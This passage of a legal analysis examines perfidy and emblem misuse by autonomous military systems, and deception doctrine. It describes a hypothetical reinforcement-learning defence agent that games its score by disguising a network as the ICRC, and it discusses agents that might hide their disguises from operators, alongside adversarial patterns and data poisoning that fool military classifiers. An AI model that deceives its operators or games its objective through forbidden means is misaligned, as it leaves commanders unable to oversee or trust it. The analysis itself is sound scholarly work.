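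On a more sceptical argument, nobody is guilty. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, notes that lawyers generally take perfidy to require consciousness and intentionality, which they ascribe only to humans. A paper on Rethinking SLIC describes a consequence for criminal law. If a robot cannot form intent, the crime may lack one of its elements, and a commander is liable for the crimes of subordinates only if a subordinate committed one. A state could then admit every fact about the carrier and still deny that a war crime took place.

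This goes too far, because it treats the carrier as a subordinate who might have committed a crime. If the carrier is a weapon, the relevant intent is that of whoever used it. The ICRC holds that the military commander is responsible for a weapon's effects whether the weapon is autonomous or remote-controlled. But being responsible for effects is different from intending to betray. A commander who sends out the carrier in good faith and is surprised to learn about the medical code did not intend the betrayal. If he reads the log the next morning and sends the carrier out again unchanged, he would find it hard to claim that he did not intend the betrayal on the second night.

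Between the astonished commander and the one who planned it all, there are many people who suspected something. Two looser standards would catch some of them:

- *Recklessness* covers someone who knew of a real risk that the system would find such a trick and deployed it regardless. A state could still escape by showing that nobody had appreciated the risk.
- *Foreseeability* covers someone who ought to have known. A state could escape only by showing that no competent developer would have predicted the trick, which becomes harder each time a lawyer publishes a prediction of it.

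White and colleagues leave open which standard should apply. Something like foreseeability already has support elsewhere in international law. *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) explains that states assessing whether a cyber operation amounts to a use of force rarely require proof that someone specifically intended the harm. They ask what effects the operation could reasonably be expected to have. But the wording of the rule on the use of force leaves room for such a test, while Article 37 requires "intent to betray". A court would have to stretch that phrase to include recklessness, and including foreseeability would amount to writing a new rule.

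State responsibility seems to avoid these problems, since a state can breach a treaty without any individual being guilty of a crime. Attribution is the easy part. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) applies the ordinary rule that a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, so hostilities its armed forces carry out with AI are attributable to it. Attribution is harder for armed groups outside the state. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the state always remains responsible through the commander who authorises a weapon's use. She would treat any future systems that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework as agents of the state, much like its organs. The state could not then disown a machine's conduct on the ground that no human chose it.

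However, attribution establishes only whose conduct it was, and a breach may require more than conduct. Pacholska gives the example of a base whose defence system mistakes villagers fleeing with machetes for attackers. Whether this mistake breaches the ban on attacking civilians depends on whether the ban has a mental element, which lawyers dispute. At least two adjudicating bodies, including the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission in 2005, have found that it does.

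For perfidy there is no such disagreement, because the treaty expressly requires a mental element. When a soldier feigns surrender, the state answers for both his act and his intent, but a machine treated as an organ of the state supplies only the act. A state could therefore accept that the carrier's conduct was attributable to it and still deny that it had breached Article 37. Its defence over the use of the medical code would be much weaker, because the rules on protective signs do not require a betrayal.

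### A defence agent that poses as the Red Cross

This gap between perfidy and the misuse of emblems is central to the most detailed scenario of a machine choosing an unlawful disguise for itself. The scenario comes from *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Articles of War, 2025), by Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, and Adriaan Wiese, who runs an autonomous systems company. It involves a cyber defence agent, a type of system that few people worry about. The agent is software that detects attacks on a military network and decides how to respond, in place of human defenders who are too few and too slow.

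The scenario runs as follows:

1. Developers train the agent by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and repeats those that score well. They give it a goal, such as fewer successful attacks, and leave the means open.
2. The agent gathers information from its surroundings, which may include databases and the internet. Past data might show that attackers hit networks affiliated with the ICRC less often, or the agent might pick up the connection from the many web pages that describe the ICRC as protected.
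3. The agent already has the means. Defence agents commonly deploy decoys, including fake systems that look over the network like somebody else's.
4. The agent makes the network under its protection look like an ICRC network. Attackers who respect the law leave it alone, and the score improves.

To illustrate the last step, suppose the network suffers 40 successful attacks a month undisguised, 25 with ordinary decoys, and 5 when it looks like the ICRC. An agent that loses a point for each successful attack does best with the third option, by 20 points. The score does not account for the fact that this option is forbidden. The disguise also works only against an enemy who obeys the law, so the agent is in effect exploiting that obedience.

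This is a reasoned scenario, and Kwik and Wiese do not report any agent that has done this, in the field or in a laboratory. Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) calls it "a logical outcome of how current AI learns", which is a little strong. If an agent trains only against simulated attackers, those attackers must spare humanitarian networks for it to learn by trial and error that the disguise works, and a designer may never have thought to include that behaviour. For agents built on language models, learning the disguise from written sources seems more plausible, and trained models have found other forbidden shortcuts in tests.

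If it did happen, the lawfulness of the disguise would depend on whom the agent imitated.

Posing as the ICRC with its emblem would breach Article 38 even though nobody intended or foresaw it. Kwik and Wiese cite a leading commentary on the Protocol, by Bothe and others, under which any improper use of these symbols is a breach "whether or not deception was consummated". The state therefore cannot excuse the breach as an unforeseen byproduct, though that excuse might still protect the individual operators from a criminal charge.

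It is harder to determine whether the agent has used an emblem at all. The drafters had physical objects in mind, and Kwik and Wiese note that lawyers still debate whether a domain name, an internet address or metadata can be a protected indicator. According to Henderson and colleagues, a soldier who puts on an ICRC armband to get into a prison camp breaks the rule, but one who only tells the guard that he is from the ICRC technically does not. A fake website with a red cross on it resembles the armband, while a server that only gives an ICRC-sounding name resembles the spoken lie, though it might deter attackers just as well.

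Posing as an ordinary civilian network seems lawful to Kwik and Wiese if the agent is purely defensive, because avoiding attack does not kill, injure or capture anyone. They compare it to camouflage. But a purely defensive agent may protect a network that is used for attacks. Henderson and colleagues consider a military headquarters disguised as a hospital in the enemy's targeting database. They would call this perfidy if the headquarters directly plans and carries out operations to kill or capture the enemy. By the same reasoning, a civilian disguise is less likely to be perfidious for a network that tracks boots and fuel than for one that directs artillery.

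Whether a defensive agent may legally pose as an enemy network is disputed. On the narrow view, the law prohibits using enemy indicators only in support of an attack, so the agent could use them. On the broad view, which follows the wording of Article 39, the law also prohibits using them to shield or protect military operations, so the agent could not use them, because its whole purpose is protection. A state outside the Protocol would presumably prefer the narrow view.

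### Limiting what the agent may imitate

Kwik and Wiese propose to add supervised learning, in which humans show the system which responses are right and wrong. Through this training, humans would decide in advance which domains, signs and internet addresses the agent may not imitate, but it could still invent decoys within those limits. Kwik and Wiese also want protected organisations to adopt authenticated digital emblems, which an agent would be very unlikely to forge.

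They concede that combining the two kinds of training is technically difficult, partly because the action space (everything the agent can do) and the observation space (everything it can detect) are too large. A defence agent can alter names, addresses, page contents, response times and traffic patterns in more combinations than any human could label. Developers can forbid the red cross image and a list of ICRC domains, but forbidding "looking humanitarian" is much harder. An agent that still gains points by deterring law-abiding attackers may stop displaying the emblem and falsely claim protected status in words instead.

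So the limits probably need a second safeguard, which is a report to the operator of every identity the agent assumes. Kwik and Wiese worry about imitation without the operator's awareness, and a list of forbidden identities doesn't cover disguises that nobody thought to include. Reports would also remove a legal defence, because an operator who learns that the agent is posing as a relief organisation and lets it continue can no longer argue that nobody knew. This gives a commander who wants to stay within the law a good reason to insist on honest reports, though it also gives a state that wants to keep that defence a reason to prefer an agent that doesn't report its disguises at all.

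## Legal arguments about machines that are deceived

In option (e), the carrier transmits a medical code and then opens fire. If enemy soldiers receive the code, hold their fire because of it and are killed, this is plainly perfidy. Suppose instead that only an automatic gun receives the code. Its software finds the code on a list of protected signals, so the gun does not fire, and the carrier kills two soldiers asleep in a dugout behind the gun. No human heard the code or knew that the carrier was there. Article 37 defines perfidy as inviting an adversary's "confidence" to lead "him to believe" that the law protects someone, and lawyers disagree about whether this definition can be met when only a machine is deceived.

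### Whether "believe" requires a human mind

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* describes a similar case on which its experts disagreed. An attacker sends malware to an official's pacemaker, which accepts it as a genuine update from the manufacturer. The attacker later makes the pacemaker malfunction, killing the official. Most of the experts considered this perfidy, but a minority argued that "confidence presupposes human involvement".

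Price, a US Marine Corps lawyer, defends the minority view, mainly on the wording of the law. Price argues that the adversary in Article 37 is someone the enemy can kill, injure or capture, and nobody can kill a computer. The official elements of the Rome Statute crime require the perpetrator to have invited the confidence or belief of "one or more persons", and the American rule for military commissions uses the same phrase. Price adds that computers have no beliefs, and that even if one did decide that something was legally protected, the commander would still be legally responsible.

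Price also thinks a wider rule would be unworkable in cyberspace. Nearly all the code in a network is civilian, so a hidden program cannot blend in without posing as civilian code. A ban on feigning civilian status to computers would rule out most cyber operations, and Price expects states would ignore it.

Price admits that his reading is awkward because it makes the attack perfidy if the official has to tap "accept" on a phone first, but not if the pacemaker installs updates automatically, even though the malware and the result are the same. His first reply is that the law often draws arbitrary lines, which he calls unsatisfying. His second is that the rule exists to protect trust between people, and an attack that deceives no person does not damage that trust.

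Velenczei came to a similar view of AI systems in 2025. She discusses a case from Bill Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer, in which engineers have programmed a weapon to hold its fire at a white flag. An enemy shows the flag, then attacks personnel while the weapon holds its fire. The enemy has invited confidence, but Velenczei doubts that the weapon can form the required belief. She cites research finding that AI systems come close to some parts of believing, such as learning to expect a recurring pattern, but still cannot form beliefs. She concludes that an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived in the sense of Article 37 is "highly limited, if not impossible". The problem is smaller if a soldier operates the weapon remotely, because then the enemy deceives the soldier.

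Boothby (2025), in *AI Warfare and the Law*, lists the meaning of "think, confidence, belief" among the matters still in progress. Van Coller (2025), in *‘AI Warfare and the Law’ by Bill Boothby*, reports that Boothby also considers new law on military AI unrealistic in the near future. If Boothby is right, lawyers will have to apply the existing legal terms.

### Functional reliance

In June 2026 Velenczei, Samuel White and Jonathan Kwik argued for the opposite result in Articles of War. In their scenario, a convoy is travelling on a contested road at dusk. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian codes, move as an evacuation would and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. A surveillance system labels the convoy medical and recommends holding fire, and a second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the label. Minutes later the convoy, made up entirely of unmanned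 carriers, releases loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) that kill some of the defenders.

White and colleagues say that this is perfidy under existing law. They argue from functional reliance, the view that a machine relies on a signal if the signal makes it withhold force as the law requires, whether or not it believes anything. They point out that the prohibition already covers a human pilot who broadcasts protected signals to fool an air defence system and then bombs people. It would be odd if replacing the pilot with software made the same trick lawful. Price would presumably answer that the pilot's case also depends on whether a person was watching the air defence screen.

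In both 2025 and 2026, Velenczei accepted that a fooled AI system neither believes nor trusts. In 2025 she concluded that this put the system more or less outside Article 37, and mentioned an emerging debate about whether the law *should* evolve to treat functional decisions as a kind of belief. In the 2026 article, she and her co-authors say that the law already covers such cases, because lawyers should read Article 37 in light of its purpose, which is to keep protective signals reliable. They cite no new treaty, judgment or incident. Kwik moved in the same direction. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Kwik had preferred to read "adversary" as meaning a human because, in Kwik's view, machines only execute their programming and so nobody can fool them.

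Their main practical argument, which they call the compliance paradox, is that the more faithfully an army builds its systems to respect protected status, the more it exposes them to an enemy who fakes that status. If faking it were lawful, armies would have a strong reason to make their systems ignore protective signs, and real ambulances would be in greater danger. Soldiers who obey the law are exposed in the same way, which is why the rule against perfidy exists, but machines make the problem worse. A system that applies a rule consistently is easy to probe, and a trick that works against one copy of the software will probably work against every copy. After one false convoy, a single software update could quickly make every gun in an army ignore medical codes.

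The paradox is a good reason to prohibit the trick, but it does not show that Article 37 does so. Price warned of the same danger in 2020, saying that armies might give up systems that tell soldiers from civilians better than people do, or relax the standards programmed into them. He proposed widening the rules on emblems and leaving the rule on perfidy unchanged.

The existing emblem rules already cover much of the convoy scenario. Recognised medical codes are protective signals, and misusing them is a breach in itself. Kwik and Wiese noted in Articles of War that this rule probably applies equally whether the misuse deceives a human or a machine. The dispute about belief therefore matters most when the deception involves no protective signal. For example, a gun might not fire because its software classifies a figure as a civilian or a wounded man.

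The purpose of the rule may not be enough to stretch the word "believe" that far. Treaty interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Purpose can help them choose between two meanings a word can have. It is much harder to use purpose to give a word a meaning it does not have, and White and colleagues concede that the machine believes nothing.

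They make a better argument briefly in their conclusion: where a machine stands in for a human decision, the law should treat it as an extension of that decision. The belief then belongs to the commander, who set the gun to spare medical vehicles because he believes the law obliges him to, and the false code exploits that belief. The surrender email in the Tallinn Manual already shows that the person deceived need not be the person killed. The weak point is that the commander has a belief about medical vehicles in general but none about this convoy, which he has never heard of. Kwik considered this argument in 2024 and did not adopt it, but it still strains the text less than crediting the gun with a belief.

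Neither version helps a prosecutor much. The Rome Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy, and the elements of this crime refer to "persons". So a state could breach Article 37 by deceiving an automatic gun, and the officer who gave the order could still escape conviction for perfidy.

Price also objects that the law lets a force use its enemy's codes and passwords because armies are supposed to guard them, and he thinks they should guard their computers in the same way. This objection works well for the pacemaker, which checked whether a file looked like a genuine update. The device was not sparing anybody because the law required it to, so functional reliance does not cover that case either. The objection works badly for the convoy, because a medical code has to stay the same and be known to the enemy. Price himself explains that emblems, unlike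 passwords, cannot do their job if their users hide them or keep changing them.

### When only machines are destroyed

Suppose the convoy's munitions destroy six unmanned launchers and a radar, and nobody is hurt. Article 37 prohibits perfidy only when a human adversary is killed, injured or captured, and White and colleagues keep "human harm" in their own definition. Their reading is broader than Price's about who can be deceived, but it is equally strict about human harm, so the false convoy has not breached the rule against perfidy on either reading.

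This result may become more common as armies put more machines and fewer people at the front. The deception damages trust about as much whether or not anyone was in the launchers, since their owner has the same reason to stop believing medical codes. The emblem rules still apply if the convoy used recognised codes. But if the carriers only looked like civilian lorries, no rule discussed so far clearly forbids what they did.

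The deception may also lead to deaths later. If the launchers were protecting an outpost and an ordinary assault overruns it that evening, a lawyer could argue that the false convoy caused the deaths there. The argument weakens with every hour and every separate decision between the deception and the deaths, because the deception has to be their proximate cause.

### Patterns that only a classifier picks up

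A human would also have recognised the convoy's signal as medical, but a machine can be deceived by things that no human would notice. In 2017 researchers at MIT printed a plastic turtle whose surface pattern led Google's image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to label it a rifle with about 90% certainty. The label stayed the same when they turned the turtle around. Such a pattern is an adversarial input, a signal or pattern crafted to make a classifier give the wrong answer. These inputs work because a classifier learns statistical associations from examples, and some of the features it relies on mean nothing to people.

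Making an adversarial input does not require access to the enemy's system while it is running, but poisoning, a related method, requires some access because it involves tampering with the training data. Kwik's title comes from an example in which an army poisons its enemy's system so that it classifies anyone in sunglasses as a civilian, then issues sunglasses to its troops.

Adversarial inputs can also make a weapon fire when it should not. Suppose someone at a market hands out bags printed with a pattern that makes a gun turret classify them as rifles, and the turret shoots the shoppers. Whoever launches an attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm and take precautions. The turret's owner might argue that the person who handed out the bags launched the attack, and that person might respond that the turret fired the shots.

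Kwik's answer is a model based on foreseeable harm. The duties of an attacker pass to the maker of the input if he intended the violence or could reasonably foresee it:

| What the input is meant to do | Example | Do the attacker's duties pass to its maker? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the weapon on its own side | The system classifies its owner's tanks as enemy tanks | Yes |
| Turn the weapon on civilians | The bags at the market | Yes |
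| Waste its fire on anything at all | A drone swarm detects tanks where there are none | Yes, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| Make it err at random | Any disturbance that lowers its accuracy | Yes, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| Make it hold its fire | Uniform patches that it classifies as "civilian" | No, unless a serious loss of military capacity counts as violence |

Kwik goes further than the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts. Under the Manual, someone who only foresees that his interference will make a weapon fire indiscriminately does not take on the attacker's duties. Kwik shifts those duties to the person who interferes because the weapon's owner often cannot detect the pattern before the weapon misfires, so nobody else could protect the civilians. The owner must still monitor his systems and guard against foreseeable interference.

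The model does not cover someone who poisons a system that its owner may or may not use next month. Kwik thinks the harm is then too remote to foresee, so the duties stay with the owner. Saboteurs who act that far ahead therefore avoid those duties, though they must still take constant care to spare civilians.

Foreseeability determines who must protect civilians when a weapon misfires, but not whether it is perfidious to use a pattern that makes a weapon hold its fire. White and colleagues give a difficult example. Their convoy could broadcast what seems to be random noise instead of medical codes, and the enemy's software would still classify it as a medical convoy.

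The noise is hard to describe as a false emblem because the emblem rules protect particular signs and signals, and the noise is not one of them. Price would extend those rules to images intended to look like an emblem to a machine. His example is a sticker that an autonomous weapon classifies as a red cross although people cannot perceive it. A similar extension to radio would cover the noise without requiring a victim or a belief. The extension would not cover a pattern that a machine labels "civilian", because civilians have no emblem.

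Calling the noise electronic warfare does not settle whether it is lawful. Jamming and false signals are usually ruses, and Kwik cites an expert manual on air warfare that lists false electronic means of deceiving the enemy as an example. But a ruse must not invite trust in legal protection. Whether the noise is a ruse depends on whether deceiving a machine counts as inviting trust. On Price's reading it doesn't, so the noise would be lawful under current law if no human relied on the label.

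On the functional reading, the noise is perfidy if its makers designed it to obtain a protected label, exploited the resulting restraint, and killed someone. Noise that makes soldiers undetectable resembles camouflage, since the gun holds its fire because it detects no target, whereas a gun that labels them civilians holds its fire because the law requires it. Kwik draws the same distinction but notes that the makers often cannot see the enemy system's output, so they may not know which effect they achieved.

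The maker's intent may be easier to prove than this suggests. An engineer who wants one specific wrong label normally has to enter it in the program that searches for the pattern, while one who will accept any error does not. An investigator who obtained the program could probably tell which the engineer wanted.

Kwik also considers a pattern that makes a weapon falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound and cancel a strike as disproportionate. His first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because no civilian is in danger, though he thinks either view is arguable.

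### A sign that a machine can check

Adversarial inputs work because classifiers label inputs by resemblance. A digital signature must instead pass an exact mathematical test, so noise that merely resembles one fails. The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a digital emblem based on this idea to mark the computer systems of hospitals and humanitarian organisations.

The ICRC's *Towards a 'digital emblem'* (2022) compared three designs. One would attach a label to a domain name, and another would build the marking into internet addresses. The third, the Authenticated Digital Emblem or ADEM, uses chains of certificates like those behind the padlock in a web browser. The ICRC settled on ADEM after nearly four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. Linker, Jackson and Basin's *An Authenticated Digital EMblem* (2023) sets out the core specification.

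In simplified form, such a check works like this:

1. A hospital creates two linked keys. It signs messages with one, which it keeps secret, and publishes the other, which anyone can use to check its signature.
2. An authority that the other side recognises, such as a government, signs a statement that the published key belongs to a protected hospital.
3. The hospital signs an emblem that names what it covers, for example the domain name of a server.
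4. Software that reaches the server fetches the emblem, checks both signatures, and checks that the emblem names this server.

If an army copies a hospital's emblem to its own server, the last check fails because the emblem contains the name of the hospital's server. The army cannot change that name without the hospital's secret key.

La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that the ICRC's director general, Pierre Krähenbühl, said at a launch event in Geneva on 9 July 2026 that no recognised digital emblem yet exists. A prototype developed with ETH Zurich still needs testing, standardisation and validation, and states have to decide how to bring the emblem into the law. Until they do, it isn't clear that forging a digital emblem would breach the emblem rules.

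The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group on digital emblems. IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* lists three documents that the group must produce in strict order: the requirements, an architecture, and a protocol for finding and validating emblems through the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. The requirements document, *Digital Emblems* by Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), was still a draft in July 2026.

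Kwik and Wiese mention that ADEM was tested at an exercise of NATO's cyber defence centre, but they give no results. The prototype shows that engineers can build a digital emblem. There is much less evidence that attackers will look for it or respect it, and Geneva Solutions' *ICRC launches a digital emblem* raises the same doubt. An attacker who does not respect the emblem could use it to find hospitals.

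A certificate also can't prove that a statement is true, only who signed it. Armies decide which of their own units carry the painted red cross, and if governments certify their medical units in the same way, a dishonest government could certify a convoy of armed carriers. The certificate would at least leave a signed record, which would make it harder to claim that a learning system had come up with the disguise by itself. Who should certify protected organisations is one of the project's open questions.

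Vehicles are harder to certify than servers. Software can check that a digital emblem names the server it has reached, but an autonomous gun would have to check that a signal comes from the lorry it is aiming at and that nobody is relaying it from a real ambulance ten kilometres away.

Certificates hardly help with white flags or the wounded. A soldier becomes protected at the moment he surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight, and no authority can certify this in advance. If every soldier carried a certificate to switch on when wounded, an unhurt soldier could switch his on too. A missing certificate also cannot count as permission to fire, because the emblem only signals a protection that the law already grants, and a hospital keeps that protection when its certificate expires.

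When a man raises a white flag, an automatic gun must either classify what its camera shows, with the weaknesses of any classifier, or hold its fire and refer the decision to a soldier. If the gun refers the decision, and the man is lying and somebody dies as a result, he has deceived the soldier, and the act is perfidy on Price's reading as well as on the functional one.

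## Military doctrine and recorded cases

US military doctrine describes how the services try to mislead the enemy without misleading their own forces. The main text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, a manual for commands that combine several services. It was last revised in 2017, and the Joint Chiefs' official chart, *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, still listed it in March 2025. The Pentagon restricts the manual's distribution (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) covers much of the same material and is public.

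Both manuals assume that human staff officers plan every deception. They are still useful for thinking about machines because they discuss at length who on one's own side should know the truth.

### How a staff plans a deception

Both manuals judge a deception by what the enemy does. A deception meant to make an enemy commander move his tanks fails if he believes every false report but leaves them where they were. Planners work backwards through a sequence called "see, think, do". They decide what the enemy should do, then what he would have to think to do it, and then what he would have to see.

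Suppose the brigade wants to keep the enemy away from the northern crossing while the carrier heads there. In the terms of the manuals, its staff would have to settle the following:

1. *Goal*, the advantage the commander wants: the carrier crosses in the north unopposed.
2. *Objective*, what the enemy must do: keep his reserve at the southern crossing until dawn.
3. *Target*, the person who can order this: the commander of the enemy battalion.
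4. *Desired perceptions*, what the target must believe: a company is heading south and will try to cross tonight.
5. *Story*, the whole situation as the target should come to understand it. It should read like a report from his own intelligence staff.
6. *Events*, what the brigade will do, with a time, a place and a person in charge for each: the carrier starts south at one o'clock, and its radio broadcast begins twenty minutes later.
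7. *Feedback and termination*, how the brigade will find out whether the enemy is reacting, and when it will stop.

The enemy commander will probably never see the carrier himself. A patrol sees it, a radio operator passes on the report, and an analyst decides whether to mention it. The manuals call this path a conduit, and planners have to estimate how long each step takes and how each person might change the message. They also look for anything that contradicts the story, such as engineers clearing mines in the north, and then hide it or find an innocent explanation for it.

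The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise planners to use far more true signs than false ones, so that the enemy still believes the story after checking it. A misleading report to an operator can also consist mostly or entirely of true information, like the carrier's three genuine photographs of an empty road.

Some deceptions make the enemy less certain by presenting several plausible plans, so that he spreads his forces out or does nothing. Others make him more certain of something false. Operation Bodyguard, which protected the Normandy landings in 1944, did both. The Allies threatened invasions through Norway and the Balkans, and they also convinced the Germans that any landing in France would come at the Pas-de-Calais.

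In this scheme, the target of deception is a human decision maker, and sensors normally only supply him with information. An automatic gun does not fit the scheme because it both detects the vehicle and decides whether to fire. But both manuals define electromagnetic deception to include misleading enemy weapons that depend on electromagnetic signals. American planners therefore already treat some machines as capable of being deceived, though this does not settle what "believe" means in Article 37.

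### Approval

Under U.S. Army doctrine, a headquarters needs approval from two levels higher for a tactical deception, which for a brigade normally means a corps. Planners also have to consult a military lawyer. The Army lists using a small force to simulate a large unit as a legitimate ruse, which covers the carrier's imitation of a company. Both manuals rule out killing or wounding by perfidy, though neither passage on perfidy mentions capture. They also rule out misusing the red cross and fighting in enemy uniform.

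A carrier that decides on its own to imitate a company bypasses both the lawyer and the corps. The brigade could get a list of permitted tricks approved in advance and let the carrier choose among them. But if the carrier's only order is to arrive before dawn, nobody yet knows which deceptions it will use, so it is difficult to see how anyone could approve them.

Doctrine treats camouflage and concealment as security measures, a category that probably covers a lorry driver who takes a back road to avoid patrols without asking a corps for permission. It is less likely to cover a broadcast that aims to change what an enemy battalion does.

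The Army sends plans so high to keep them consistent with everything else the force is doing. The Joint Chiefs give examples of what can go wrong. In 1944 and 1945 the 23rd Headquarters Special Troops, a secret American unit of 1,100 men, staged 21 deceptions. At Brest it simulated a build-up of tanks, and the Germans apparently believed it. Because of poor coordination, a real American armoured unit then tried to attack there. In a similar operation, a German commander thought that American tanks were about to overrun him, so he attacked first, which the Americans had not wanted.

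In the second operation, the deception did harm because the enemy believed it, which planners call "catastrophic success". The carrier could cause similar harm if its radio traffic drew an artillery barrage meant for a company onto a nearby village or friendly outpost. Training a machine only to arrive on time does not discourage this, so its designers would also have to count such harm in its score.

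### Who is told

Militaries often deliberately keep deceptions secret from their own troops. Only a few people know the whole plan, and others learn only the parts they need. The Army manual also mentions unwitting participants, who help with a deception without knowing it. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, security may require that only selected senior commanders and staff officers know which actions are purely deceptive, though they admit that this can confuse the force. Even after a deception ends, they usually advise against revealing it to friendly forces.

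Planners must keep the commander informed about how a deception is going, because he decides whether to change or stop it. The Joint Chiefs also tell staffs to identify and isolate the information that a deception generates, in case someone on the staff mistakes it for fact and reports it to him. For example, if a brigade uses a false radio network to simulate a company, that company should not appear on the brigade's own map.

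Doctrine therefore partly resolves the problem of the neighbouring battalion that picks up the carrier's broadcast and asks for artillery. The carrier must tell the brigade about the broadcast, and the brigade decides who else must know. The Joint Chiefs make planners responsible for knowing what friendly forces are planning, so that units unaware of the deception do not act on false information. The carrier may have orders to hide the broadcast from the battalion, but if it also hides it from the brigade, the brigade loses its chance to prevent an accident.

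This makes operator honesty harder to build than a rule of lying to the enemy and telling the truth to friends. The carrier may have to withhold the truth from friendly soldiers while giving a full account to a headquarters staffed by people in the same uniform. Engineers who train it to withhold the truth from those soldiers will want good evidence that it has not also learned to withhold it from headquarters. A human deception officer has the same divided duties, but unlike a carrier out of radio contact, he can usually ask when he is unsure who is entitled to know.

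The manuals contain a useful model for reporting, in which planners give every deceptive event its own number on a schedule, with a time, a place and somebody in control. An autonomous carrier could add an entry to such a schedule whenever it started a deception. The brigade could then compare the entries with what its radio receivers had picked up.

That comparison matters because deceiving someone generally gets harder as he gains more sources with which to check the real situation, a maxim the Joint Chiefs call "Jones' dilemma". They mean enemy commanders, but it applies equally well to operators. A brigade that relies entirely on the carrier's log has nothing to check it against. Another maxim, "Magruder's principle", holds that it is easier to maintain a belief the target already has than to change it. An operator who expects an uneventful trip would therefore be the easiest to convince,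 falsely, that the trip was uneventful.

The rules on deceiving the home public are stricter. Deception planners may not target or mislead the American public, Congress or the US news media, and lawyers and press officers check plans for that risk. The ban is hard to apply when the enemy reads American newspapers. The U.S. Army's definition of conduits to a deception target, taken from joint doctrine, includes "foreign and domestic news media" among its examples. A planner can perhaps use domestic media and still comply with the ban by letting journalists report a real troop movement that the enemy will misread, although American readers may misread it too.

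The services also run information campaigns aimed at foreign audiences, and these mostly stick to the truth. Both manuals explain that no law or policy requires this. The services need people to believe the next message. The same applies to a machine's reports, since an operator who finds one false report from the carrier will have to doubt all the others.

### Reviews, interfaces and the UN talks

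Doctrine governs how forces use a system once they have it, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not bind the United States, which reviews new weapons under its own policy.

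*Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* (2025), an article on AI-generated fake recordings in war, treats deepfake technology as a means or method of warfare, which would bring it under this duty. The same reasoning would cover software that selects disguises, even on an unarmed vehicle. It is less clear how a reviewer should assess such software. Whether the system would choose to send a medical code without an order is a better question than whether it could send one, since almost any programmable transmitter could, and nobody would ban transmitters for that reason. If the software keeps learning after the review, the answer may soon be out of date.

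The American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is more about operators. CSIS reports that the presidential memorandum that ordered an update in June 2026 also ordered annual reviews from then on. The following describes the 2023 version.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires testing to establish that the system works as expected under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Such an enemy would presumably try to deceive the system, so a thorough test should include false signals.

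These requirements overlap with operator honesty but do not guarantee it. Status feedback would probably show the brigade that the carrier's transmitter was on, but it might not show that the carrier was using it to imitate a company. An interface can also be easy to understand and still display false information.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or cyberspace capabilities, so it wouldn't cover the ammunition carrier or the network defence agent that poses as the Red Cross. These exclusions are understandable because the directive is mainly meant to prevent weapons from attacking the wrong targets, but they leave out some of the systems for which deception would be most useful.

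New international rules may follow, but not soon. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, describes more than a decade of UN talks in Geneva without a result. The last round, in 2026, involved 128 states and a draft known as the rolling text. The mandate for the talks ran until September 2026, and a review conference in November was to decide what to do with the draft. At a separate summit on military AI in Spain, China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration.

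Hiebert presents human control as the central issue and does not mention deception in his account of the talks or the draft. A rule on human control could affect the law of deception indirectly. If a person has to approve each attack, the one deceived by a false surrender is more likely to be a person, in which case lawyers would not need to decide whether a machine can believe anything.

### Cases since 2022

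In each of the following cases, people seem to have chosen the deception, and machines either carried it out or were what people wanted to get past. The cases are therefore much better evidence of how armies use machines in deception than of what a machine would choose by itself. Many of the facts come from one side of a war, and no account rests on a court judgment or an official inquiry.

Decoy drones are the simplest case. Russia sends cheap unarmed drones towards Ukraine alongside armed ones, so that the defenders waste missiles on them. Article 37 gives decoys as an example of a ruse, and in the American manuals, one function of deception is to make the enemy waste combat power. People set the routes that the decoys follow. The legal position would be different for a decoy built to look like an air ambulance.

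The Ukrainian attack of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia is harder to classify. Ukraine launched small drones from civilian-looking lorries that it had brought close to the airfields. People planned the disguise, and the drones' ability to keep flying without the pilot's signal played no part in it.

A critic could argue that Russian guards would have attacked the lorries if they had known what was inside, and that they held back because civilian lorries are protected. For those who accept that feigned civilian status covers objects, that would put the case closer to the *Cole* than to the car in Damascus. The best defence is that the drones were aimed at aircraft, and destroying aircraft is not enough to breach Article 37. If the attack killed or injured someone on an airfield, lawyers would have to argue about whether the disguise caused the death or injury. Either way, Russian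 soldiers now have a reason to suspect lorries parked near air bases, which makes lorry drivers less safe.

In September 2025, a US aircraft reportedly without military markings attacked an alleged drug boat. If the aircraft deceived anyone, it did so by its appearance, and there is no suggestion that software chose that appearance. Because its transponder broadcast its military identity, the case shows that a single craft can inform one audience and mislead another at the same time without advanced technology.

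#### Hiding from drones

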